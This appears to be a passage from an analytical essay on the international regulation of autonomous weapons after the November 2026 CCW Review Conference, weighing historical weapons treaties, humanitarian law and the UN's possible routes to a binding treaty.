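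There is almost no evidence of autonomous weapons being used in Sudan. The OECD's *AI-Powered Drones Cause Harm in Modern Warfare Across Multiple Conflicts* (2024), an automatically generated summary, mentions harm from Iranian "AI-powered" drones in Sudan and Yemen but does not show that any of them selected a target. In the Middle East, the prominent recent cases involve software that advises people. Israel has used a database called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas, and Small Wars Journal describes AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war. Such software can contribute to unlawful attacks, but counting it as an autonomous weapon would exaggerate how far autonomous weapons have spread.

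Campaigners themselves told ABC News that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances. Their use seems to be increasing, but the lack of a treaty is probably not the main cause. Jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to remove the radio link from their drones, and a suitable computer costs a few hundred dollars. A treaty that Russia had not joined would not have stopped the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but it might have slowed the spread of similar drones to armies with less need for them.

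### How military practice becomes acceptable

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, have developed the most detailed account of how using autonomous weapons could lead to their acceptance. They define norms as standards of appropriate behaviour and divide them into fundamental and procedural norms. Fundamental norms concern what is right, and states usually debate them in public. Procedural norms concern what works within an organisation, such as firing quickly enough to stop a missile. Engineers and soldiers establish these as they design, test and operate weapons, often without intending to set a standard. Once a procedure is routine, people may start to treat it as right.

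Bode and Huelss call this "silent norm-making", and their main example is air defence. Crews have worked with automated air defences for decades. They are often formally in control, but may have only seconds to decide and no independent way to check the computer's output. In 2003 an American Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. After such accidents, investigators tend to blame the operators, and armies keep the systems. Bode and Huelss argue that these practices have set a low standard of human control, which no government ever proposed at a conference.

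The two-tier proposal gives this account some support, since even supporters of strict rules would let navies keep their automatic guns. Existing practice has therefore influenced what treaty supporters ask for. Bode and Huelss also warn that such practices may make binding rules harder to agree on, which is plausible because armies will resist a standard their current equipment cannot meet.

The account is weaker as a prediction about public acceptance. Bode and Huelss cite American drone strikes, which 75 per cent of American voters approved of in a 2013 poll. But the poll does not show that familiarity produced the approval, and the strikes attracted years of protest. Governments' support for negotiating on the Geneva text grew in the year to September 2026 as reports of autonomous weapons use accumulated, which is the opposite of what the normalisation argument would suggest. Military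 practice and public diplomacy can evidently differ for a long time, and the theory does not establish which will prevail.

Governments also cannot protest against autonomous targeting they don't know about. Small Wars Journal points out, however, that armies may adapt to disputed reports of it before anyone has confirmed them.

### Whether legal silence is permission

In 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer. France argued that Turkey could do this only if a rule of international law allowed it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, rejected that argument in 1927 on its president's casting vote. It held that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed". The ruling gave rise to what lawyers call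 the Lotus principle, that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit.

The International Court of Justice has taken a similar approach to weapons. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), it held that no rule limits a state's level of armaments unless that state has accepted one. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it observed that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, not by failing to authorise them. But the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, warned against treating the absence of a prohibition as permission.

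If the Lotus principle holds, an autonomous weapon is legal until a rule forbids it or a particular use of it. The Review Conference's failure to start treaty negotiations did not change this, so it cannot have made these weapons more normal in the legal sense. Silence can still affect how customary law forms later, so opponents of autonomous weapons have a reason to protest publicly when they learn of a case like Zaporizhzhia.

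### What happened after earlier rules failed

Governments have tried to regulate several weapons before or soon after their first use in war, with very different results.

| Weapon | Early rule | What followed | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air | Five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons (1899) | Bombing of cities in both world wars | Treaty protection of civilians from air attack (1977) |
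| Gas | Ban on projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas (1899) | Mass use in the First World War | Bans on use (1925) and possession (1993) |
| Submarines | Duty to protect crews before sinking merchant ships (1930, reaffirmed in 1936) | Unrestricted attacks in the Second World War | No comparable new treaty |
| Blinding lasers | Ban (1995) | No confirmed use in combat | None needed so far |

The balloon ban shows how quickly restraint can disappear once a weapon looks useful. The delegates who agreed to it in 1899 were giving up a crude and inaccurate method. When renewal came up in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed it. Britain had refused to ratify the original ban but now supported an extension, because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The first successful bombing from an aircraft followed in 1911. Lawyers drafted detailed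 rules on air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them.

The first limit on gas weapons also failed to prevent their use. The 1899 Hague Declaration covered only projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas, though many states reserved the right to retaliate with it. Italy later used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China. But the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely did not use gas on the battlefield, and in 1993 states banned possession too.

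The submarine rules broke down in that same war. They required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, which was dangerous on the surface and often impossible. Germany abandoned the rules in stages, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules, but they did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in a similar way. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the security scholar Herbert Lin's view that unrestricted submarine warfare undermined agreed norms.

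The submarine case therefore suggests that common use can make a weapon's use acceptable, but that this acceptance does not carry over to other weapons. The same governments that sank merchant ships without warning mostly refrained from using gas against each other's armies. States also kept making rules after earlier failures. They adopted the gas protocol seven years after a war in which they had broken both the gas declaration and the older limits on bombing towns. In 1936 naval powers reaffirmed the submarine rules, two years after a disarmament conference had failed to abolish bombers.

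Rules seem to carry over between closely related weapons. In 1868 European states banned small exploding bullets. Thirty years later Britain was making bullets that expanded in the body, and it argued that the ban did not cover them. Other delegations at the 1899 Hague conference answered that the two kinds were much alike and banned expanding bullets as well. Britain accepted that ban in 1907.

Scholars who compared the rules on explosive bullets, air bombing and blinding lasers concluded in 2025 that early regulation has value even if it fails at first, because it gives later negotiators a text and arguments to build on. For example, the unadopted air-warfare rules of 1923 gave the League of Nations a basis for condemning the bombing of cities in Spain and China, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963. The scholars accept that the effort to ban autonomous weapons before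 their use appears to have failed, but they argue that this does not rule out later controls.

This conclusion is sound but limited, because over a long enough period almost any early failure will precede some later success. Treaty protection against air attack came 78 years after the balloon ban, and by then bombers had destroyed much of Europe and Japan. It is also hard to know whether states would have written the 1977 rules anyway. For autonomous weapons, the finding is mainly a reason to value the elements that the CCW parties endorsed in 2026, since later negotiators can use them even if the 2028 deadline passes without a treaty.

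The timing of new rules still matters. In an article for the ICRC (2019), Neil Renic applies the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, but has become entrenched by the time they are clear. According to a University of Oxford seminar notice, Renic has since distinguished three moments for regulation: before a weapon is used, while it is new and not yet widespread, and after long and wide use. Drones that choose their own targets on land are now at the second stage. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* finds that clear limits influenced development when states set them early, as with blinding lasers, whereas rules for entrenched weapons such as landmines took longer and proved easier to reverse.

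### Which other technologies could be affected

Failure to regulate autonomous weapons would most likely affect other military uses of AI. According to SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the choices made about autonomous weapons are likely to influence the regulation of military AI more broadly. This would probably happen through shared standards. If governments came to accept that an operator who glances at a drone's proposed target for three seconds is exercising adequate control, it would be difficult to demand more from an officer who approves a list of names generated by software. Drone swarms and armed border-control robots also raise the question of how much human judgement is enough.

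Failure to regulate autonomous weapons should have less effect on weapons that raise different questions. An international treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, and the case against them has nothing to do with who selects a target. Talks on cyber operations and on weapons in space have their own participants and disputes. Failure in Geneva might make diplomats more pessimistic about these subjects, but that would reflect less confidence in the UN, not a change in how governments view the weapons.

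Nobody appears to have shown that failing to regulate one weapon causes failure to regulate the next. *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war* (2016) notes that international lawyers have paid relatively little attention to how the law developed in response to earlier technologies. Such a link would also be hard to show, because military usefulness can explain both failures. An essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, concludes that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* similarly argues that few states will prohibit autonomous weapons while they regard them as the future of warfare. If the next technology is equally useful, states may refuse to regulate it regardless of how the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons turned out.

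Better evidence would be a government citing the lack of rules on autonomous weapons as a reason to oppose rules on something else. Diplomats do cite successful treaties as precedents. In 2016 China said it supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the one for blinding lasers. Diplomats could also cite a failure, but that would be less useful because a state that opposes new rules can object without citing any example.

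### The objection that no weapon is wholly unregulated

Humanitarian law covers every weapon, including those not yet invented, so the phrase "unregulated new weapons" is legally misleading. Whoever sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia had the same duties towards civilians as a pilot flying the mission would have had.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to examine weapons in advance. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states, including Russia, have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. A proper review of an autonomous drone would cover what its sensors can distinguish, how it behaves when it loses contact and where a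 commander could lawfully use it.

The Martens clause is meant to cover cases that treaties do not. It keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed it in 1899, and versions of it appear in Additional Protocol I and in the preamble of the CCW. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. On this view, other weapons remain subject to law even when a negotiation fails. Specific rules may even do harm if they are written too early, for a technology that then develops differently.

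The objection is correct about the law but overstates how well it works in practice. Only a small minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for Article 36 reviews. Those states rarely publish the results, and the protocol does not require them to. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government reviewed a drone carefully, hastily or not at all. Israel, India and Turkey, which all develop or use weapons with autonomous functions, have not joined the protocol.

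Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table, not the final gate* points out that the duty to review weapons lies with states and not with the companies that design them, and that legal questions often arise too late to change a design cheaply. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues more generally that international law neglects preparation for war, when governments and companies make many of the important design choices. Software updates make reviewing autonomous weapons harder still. A lawyer may approve a drone that recognises only tanks, and a later version of its software may recognise people. A conscientious government would review the drone again, but another might decide that it no longer counted as a new weapon.

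Even a perfect review applies only existing law, so the reviewer has to approve any use the law allows, whatever the public thinks of it. Bode and Huelss describe humanitarian law as permissive because commanders can usually find a justification for force within the limits it sets. Governments also disagree about what those limits require. UNIDIR's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes months of consultations held to collect views on how the law applies to autonomous weapons, more than five years after the expert group agreed that it applies.

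The Martens clause is unlikely to settle those disagreements. Some lawyers treat it as an independent standard that can make a weapon unlawful, and Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons fail it. Others read it only as a reminder that customary law still applies in cases that treaties don't cover. No international court has outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone.

The realistic danger is that new weapons will remain subject only to general rules, which the armies that want to use them interpret in private. This has worked tolerably well for naval guns that fire at missiles. It works much worse for drones that search for people, because the general rules do not settle whether a machine may select a person as a target.

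### When a weak text could do more harm than silence

An agreed text can do more than silence to make a practice acceptable. Without one, a government that uses autonomous drones can say only that nothing forbids them. If the CCW parties adopted an instrument that called for "appropriate" human judgement and left each state to define the word, that government could say that its practice met an international standard and that its critics were asking for more than states had agreed to. The procedural norms that Bode and Huelss find in air defence would then have the explicit approval they now lack.

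The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons illustrates the risk. Its definition, unchanged after more than forty years, covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Armies can therefore treat white phosphorus shells as smoke munitions outside the definition, even though the shells cause terrible burns. The Lieber Institute counts incendiary weapons among the cases where loopholes weakened the rules.

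The 1925 gas protocol was weak in a different way. It let states make and store gas, and its many reservations reduced it, for some parties, to a promise not to use gas first. But it plainly condemned the use of gas, with no exception for the kinds that armies most wanted, so later negotiators could extend the ban to possession without first undoing an approved exception.

A modest text on autonomous weapons could lead to stronger rules or make them harder to adopt. A ban on automatic attacks on people in towns would leave most autonomous weapons legal, but states could widen it later. A longer text that declared current military practice sufficient for every kind of autonomous weapon would look more comprehensive but be much harder to correct.

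## Whether the UN would lose power over new weapons

In the last hours of the Geneva talks in November 2026, Brazil's Frederico Meyer warned that leaving without a deal would be terrible for the UN. A broader worry is that if the UN cannot regulate autonomous weapons, it will lose power over whatever weapons come next. This argument depends on two assumptions: that the UN's influence comes from producing rules, and that failure on autonomous weapons would weaken that influence. Treaty supporters who use the argument must also assume that a binding treaty would preserve the UN's influence.

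### What power the UN has over weapons

The UN Charter gives the organisation little direct control over which weapons states may own. Article 11 lets the General Assembly consider the principles of disarmament and arms regulation and make recommendations about them. Article 26 gives the Security Council a larger task. The Council is supposed to draw up plans for a system of arms regulation, with help from the permanent members' military chiefs, and submit them to all UN members.

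The Council has never submitted such a plan. It set up a commission on conventional weapons in 1947, but in 1949 the Soviet Union vetoed a proposal for governments to report their forces and let inspectors check the figures. Even if the Council had finished a plan, it would have submitted it to UN members as a proposal.

The General Assembly created a separate commission on atomic energy in 1946. Ebo and Prizeman note that the commission made decisions by majority. That December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to endorse an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan needed Soviet cooperation and never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

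The Council has used its binding powers over weapons more narrowly, as in Resolution 1540 and in arms embargoes. It can forbid every state to sell arms to a particular country or armed group, and appoint experts to look for violations. The experts who reported the Kargu-2 drone in Libya were monitoring such an embargo. Permanent members can veto these measures too, as Russia did in 2024 when it blocked the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

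The UN's other, softer powers are to bring governments together, put subjects on their agenda, administer treaties and give agreements legitimacy. In July 2026 it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. A military alliance or a group of AI companies could not easily have assembled those countries.

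Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He concedes that the UN and other post-war institutions are "today not adequately equipped" to deal with power moving from states to a few companies and individuals.

The UN has never had the power to ban a weapon that a permanent member wants to keep. But it could lose its place as the forum where most governments expect to discuss new weapons, and some of the authority of its texts.

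### The CCW's failure and the UN's

The CCW is a treaty body rather than an organ of the UN, and Ebo and Prizeman point out that it is not subsidiary to the General Assembly. The UN provides staff and meeting rooms, and the Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, keeps the official text and records which states have joined. Only the parties make decisions, and the UN cannot change how they vote. About 67 UN members do not belong to the CCW, so they had no say in its decision in November 2026. Those countries do have a vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, where a large majority had called for negotiations three weeks earlier.

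Governments' warnings were mostly about the CCW too. Løvold quotes Belgium as saying in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence in the capacity of the CCW", and Pakistan as speaking during the Review Conference of a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Belgium was one of the seven states proposing a protocol, so its warning was partly meant to put pressure on the others. The warning in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the conference, was about civilians rather than institutions.

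Many people will not distinguish the CCW from the UN. The headline on Deen's report, for example, described the talks as the UN's attempt to regulate killer robots. A decision that none of the UN's organs made therefore does some damage to the UN's reputation. A government that wants to discredit the UN can also blame it for a deadlock that the government helped to cause.

### How much the UN's influence depends on producing rules

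The UN's experience with the Conference on Disarmament suggests that the UN does not lose its role in making rules when one forum is deadlocked. The conference has 65 member states, meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. The General Assembly gave it the role of single negotiating body in 1978, when members wanted one of limited size. Its last substantive negotiation produced the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996.

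Ebo and Prizeman explain that its members have since been unable to agree on what to negotiate. Some want a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for bombs, while others give priority to a convention on nuclear weapons as a whole, or to binding promises not to use them against states that have none.

While the conference was deadlocked, states used the General Assembly to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty and start negotiating the nuclear ban. But no forum has produced a treaty on fissile material, because such a treaty would achieve little without the states that make the material. The deadlock therefore hurt the UN most on subjects where a treaty depends on the nuclear powers. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people could begin without the main military powers, but it too would be much less effective without them.

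Reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have a similar record. Almost every state belongs to the treaty, and the parties normally review it every five years. In 2015 they failed to agree on a final document because of a dispute over plans for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In 2022 Russia blocked that year's final document over its language on Ukraine.

The third failure in a row came on 22 May 2026, when four weeks of talks ended without consensus, even on a weakened text. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), a sharply critical account that blames Russia and the United States equally, traces how the drafts became weaker. The drafters "recalled" past disarmament commitments instead of reaffirming them, and changed "urge" to "call on" in an appeal to the nuclear powers. They also removed a passage on AI in nuclear command and control that only Russia had opposed in earlier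 drafts.

The NPT remains in force despite the three failures. It still forbids its parties without nuclear weapons to acquire them and requires them to accept international inspections, although Rauf notes that attacks on Iran's nuclear sites caused inspectors to lose track of material there. A treaty can therefore restrain states for decades without new decisions. But this is little help with new technology, since the NPT was drafted in 1968 and contains nothing about AI, and the 2026 review was a chance to address it.

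The UN therefore does need to produce something new to keep its influence over new weapons, but it need not be a treaty. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), a report on the Secretary-General's outside advisers, expects confidence-building measures for emerging technologies to remain non-binding in the near term. The advisers suggest voluntary declarations, incident notifications and emergency communication channels. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border and attacked a patrol, a working channel between the two armies might do more to prevent escalation in the first hour than a treaty would.

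Several of the advisers also thought the main problem was poor compliance with international law and weak enforcement, rather than gaps in the law. If they are right, a new treaty would do less for the UN's influence than its supporters hope. But the argument is weaker for autonomous weapons than for most subjects, because governments disagree about what existing law requires when a machine selects people as targets.

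### Three ways to lose influence

The phrase "losing power" can refer to several different outcomes.

| Outcome | Earlier example | What the UN loses |
|---|---|---|
| A forum stops producing decisions | Conference on Disarmament since 1996 | Time, and confidence in that forum |
| States write the rules elsewhere | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Influence over who negotiates and on what terms |
| Powerful states ignore the rules | Russia's use of mines in Ukraine | Belief that rules restrain anyone |

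The paralysis of one forum is the easiest of these losses to make up for, because states can take the subject to another UN body, as they did after the NPT review failed in 2015. That year, 138 states voted in the General Assembly to set up a working group on nuclear disarmament, according to Human Rights Watch, and the nuclear ban treaty followed within two years.

The UN may still administer rules that states write outside it. States negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty and the cluster munitions convention outside the UN, yet Human Rights Watch points out that the Secretary-General is the depositary for both, receives the parties' reports and convenes their meetings. UN agencies also advised the negotiators.

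Changing the forum would not stop states from ignoring rules, and a new treaty could make this problem more visible. If the UN adopted a ban and Russia, as a non-party, kept using autonomous drones against people, it would break no legal obligation, but many observers would still conclude that UN rules do not matter.

The talks on autonomous weapons have so far led to only part of the first loss. The CCW parties can still make decisions and have agreed to draft a text, but they cannot agree to make it binding. The bigger danger for the UN is that the countries with the most advanced military AI will settle the important questions among themselves.

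### Talks on military AI outside the UN

Governments discuss military AI in at least three settings outside the UN's formal disarmament bodies. One is the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), first held in the Netherlands in 2023 and then in South Korea in 2024. Companies and researchers attend as well as governments, and the agenda can include the targeting software that the Geneva text leaves out. But SIPRI observes that REAIM has no authority to make law. Support for its texts has also fallen. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, fewer than had supported the 2024 text. The United States and China did not endorse it.

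The US political declaration of 2023, which needed no ratification, lists good practices for armed forces. Governments that endorse it say they will review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration can help allied armies adopt similar procedures, but it doesn't prohibit any weapon and provides no way to deal with a government that endorses it and then ignores it.

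The talks between the United States and China involve fewer governments but could have more effect. In September 2026 Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

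Two leaders can change their armies' orders without waiting for 128 parties to agree, and an incident channel could prevent a malfunction from leading to war. However, other governments cannot check compliance with an unwritten promise, and the promise does not apply to Russia, Israel or Turkey. Its reported wording is also so loose that a commander who switches on a drone and sends it to look for soldiers is "involved" in the decision, even if the drone's software picks each target.

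None of these talks has taken rule-making away from the UN, because none has produced binding rules. They have also contributed to the UN's work. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, brought a resolution on military AI to the First Committee. The committee adopted it, although SIPRI notes that China abstained.

The United Nations advisers warn that AI governance is spreading across many processes outside the UN, which could make it fragmented and inconsistent. But they also value regional and bilateral initiatives, and think the UN's particular contribution is to develop confidence-building measures within a framework that includes every country.

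Having a say in the rules matters most to countries that will never build advanced military AI but may have it used on their territory. Guterres said in November that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. If those two countries agreed privately on what counts as human control, their allies and customers would probably adopt the same standard without having helped to write it. The UN would keep its procedures but lose influence over the content of the rules.

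### Guterres's proposals after the Review Conference

Two days after the Review Conference ended, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres proposed a global framework for managing the risks of AI. He asked governments to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

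Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he addressed the Security Council the next day and again called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. He also told the Council that it had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace and security. That duty is close to the purpose of Article 26, but any permanent member could veto a plan to restrict autonomous weapons.

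The proposed AI framework would be a poor substitute for a weapons treaty. It mainly covers the most advanced AI models, which small autonomous drones do not need. When the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in 2025, it limited both to non-military uses. Governments could give a new framework a wider scope, but the states that oppose binding rules on weapons in Geneva would have the same reasons to oppose them in the new framework.

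The framework could still strengthen the UN indirectly. Independent testing of AI systems would give it expertise that it could later apply to weapons, and incident reports could show how AI systems fail outside the laboratory. However, Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the one-year deadline. Governments did not meet his 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

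### Routes to a treaty

Supporters of a binding treaty can stay in the CCW until 2028, ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, or organise their own process.

| | CCW | General Assembly conference | Stand-alone process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 128 parties | All UN members that attend | States that accept the goal |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Vote if agreement fails | Chosen by participants, probably with a vote |
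| Policing and border control | Unlikely to cover them | Could cover them | Could cover them |
| UN's role | Staff, meeting rooms, depositary | Convenes the negotiation | Possibly depositary and adviser |
| Main weakness | One objection can stop a treaty | Major powers may boycott it | Major powers probably stay away |

Only the General Assembly route puts the negotiation under a UN organ. The CCW route keeps it in a treaty body that the UN supports, and a stand-alone process takes it outside the UN, although the Secretary-General could still administer the resulting treaty.

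Human Rights Watch studied the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons and identified four conditions that helped them succeed: a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear deadlines, and the inclusion of many states, international bodies and civil society groups. The CCW does badly on the first two. It now has a 2028 deadline, but for a text and a recommendation on its legal form, not for a treaty. Its inclusiveness is also uncertain. In July 2022 Russia and India interrupted a campaign group's representative to try to stop the group from commenting on a draft, and the chair ruled that it could continue.

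A General Assembly conference could meet most of these conditions if its mandate named a treaty as the goal and set a date. All UN members could attend, but campaigners might have less access than in a stand-alone process. In the nuclear ban negotiations, states excluded civil society groups and the ICRC from the closed meetings that finalised the text. A stand-alone process could meet all four conditions because its organisers would choose the goal, the rules and the terms of participation.

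These conditions explain how states produce a strong treaty quickly, which is how Human Rights Watch, a campaigner for such treaties, measures success. They are less useful for predicting whether a treaty will change what armies do. The nuclear ban process largely met the conditions but has not removed any warheads. Human Rights Watch replies that a stand-alone process can attract users of the weapon, since two thirds of the states that had used or produced cluster munitions helped write the ban on them. A similar turnout for autonomous weapons would be hard to achieve if the United States, Russia, Israel, China and India all stayed away.

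SIPRI is more cautious about opening new routes and describes four trade-offs. A broader discussion could cover targeting software and human rights, but it might reopen debate over the description of autonomous weapons that took years to agree. A second forum would provide an alternative if the CCW fails, but it could duplicate the CCW's work or produce an incompatible text. With more forums, some governments might become less committed to all of them. Including more participants would slow the talks, especially if their technical knowledge varied.

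Duplicate forums would burden small states most. A ministry with one disarmament diplomat cannot follow the CCW, a conference in New York and a REAIM summit in the same year, so adding forums to make the process more inclusive could leave some countries with less influence.

SIPRI also reported that CCW members wanted the expert group to finish its mandate before anyone started a parallel process. That mandate ended in 2026, but they can make the same argument under its replacement until 2028. Human Rights Watch responds that the principles states agreed in 2019 call the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which implies that there may be others.

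Judging by a vote in October 2026, the General Assembly route appears to have enough support. The First Committee's resolution received 163 votes for and 5 against. Two thirds of the votes cast was 112, so up to 51 supporters could have voted against the resolution without defeating it. The 2016 resolution that convened the nuclear ban conference received 123 votes, by Human Rights Watch's count. But the October resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, and some governments supported it because it left the subject there. They might oppose a conference that competed with the CCW.

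### The case against going ahead without the major powers

A treaty adopted by vote could also damage the UN. In a 2017 statement reproduced by Ebo and Prizeman, France argued that the nuclear ban "deepens political divisions" and tends to undermine the foundations of multilateralism, which it identified as dialogue and cooperation aimed at consensus. On this view, the UN has authority because the most powerful states accept its decisions, and it loses some of that authority whenever those states ignore a vote.

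France has its own nuclear arsenal to protect, but its argument has some basis, because the nuclear ban has added to the friction in the NPT. Rauf reports that in 2026 France resisted even a neutral mention that the ban treaty exists. However, the ban did not cause the NPT reviews to fail. The 2015 review failed two years before states adopted the ban, and the 2022 review failed over Ukraine. The nuclear powers were also modernising their arsenals for reasons unrelated to the ban.

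SIPRI raises the more practical concern that Russia or the United States might lose interest in the Geneva expert group if treaty supporters moved their efforts to New York. Officials who now argue over definitions of human control might then stop meeting at all. The group is one of the few remaining forums where major powers discuss arms control. It has become more valuable since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired without a successor.

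The major powers stayed in the CCW after other states negotiated the mine ban elsewhere, and they accepted its protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. They also kept negotiating there on cluster munitions for three years after other states banned them in 2008. The forum's value still depends on whether those powers use it to negotiate. Russia has blocked the agenda twice since 2022, which suggests that it places limited value on the discussion.

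A binding treaty's effect on the UN's influence would depend on which states joined and whether they complied. If several states with advanced drones joined, a treaty adopted by vote would show that the General Assembly can make rules that matter to armies, even without unanimous support. If few of them joined, the treaty would express the majority's view but leave the important decisions to the United States, China and Russia. A voluntary text that changed those governments' military orders would do more for the UN's influence than such a treaty.

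Supporters could delay choosing a route by asking the General Assembly in 2027 to schedule a conference for 2029, to be held only if the CCW parties have not adopted a binding protocol by then. This would avoid parallel negotiations for two years and give the United States a reason to bargain while it can still block a text it dislikes. It would put less pressure on Russia, which might prefer a conference it could boycott to a protocol it would have to oppose openly.
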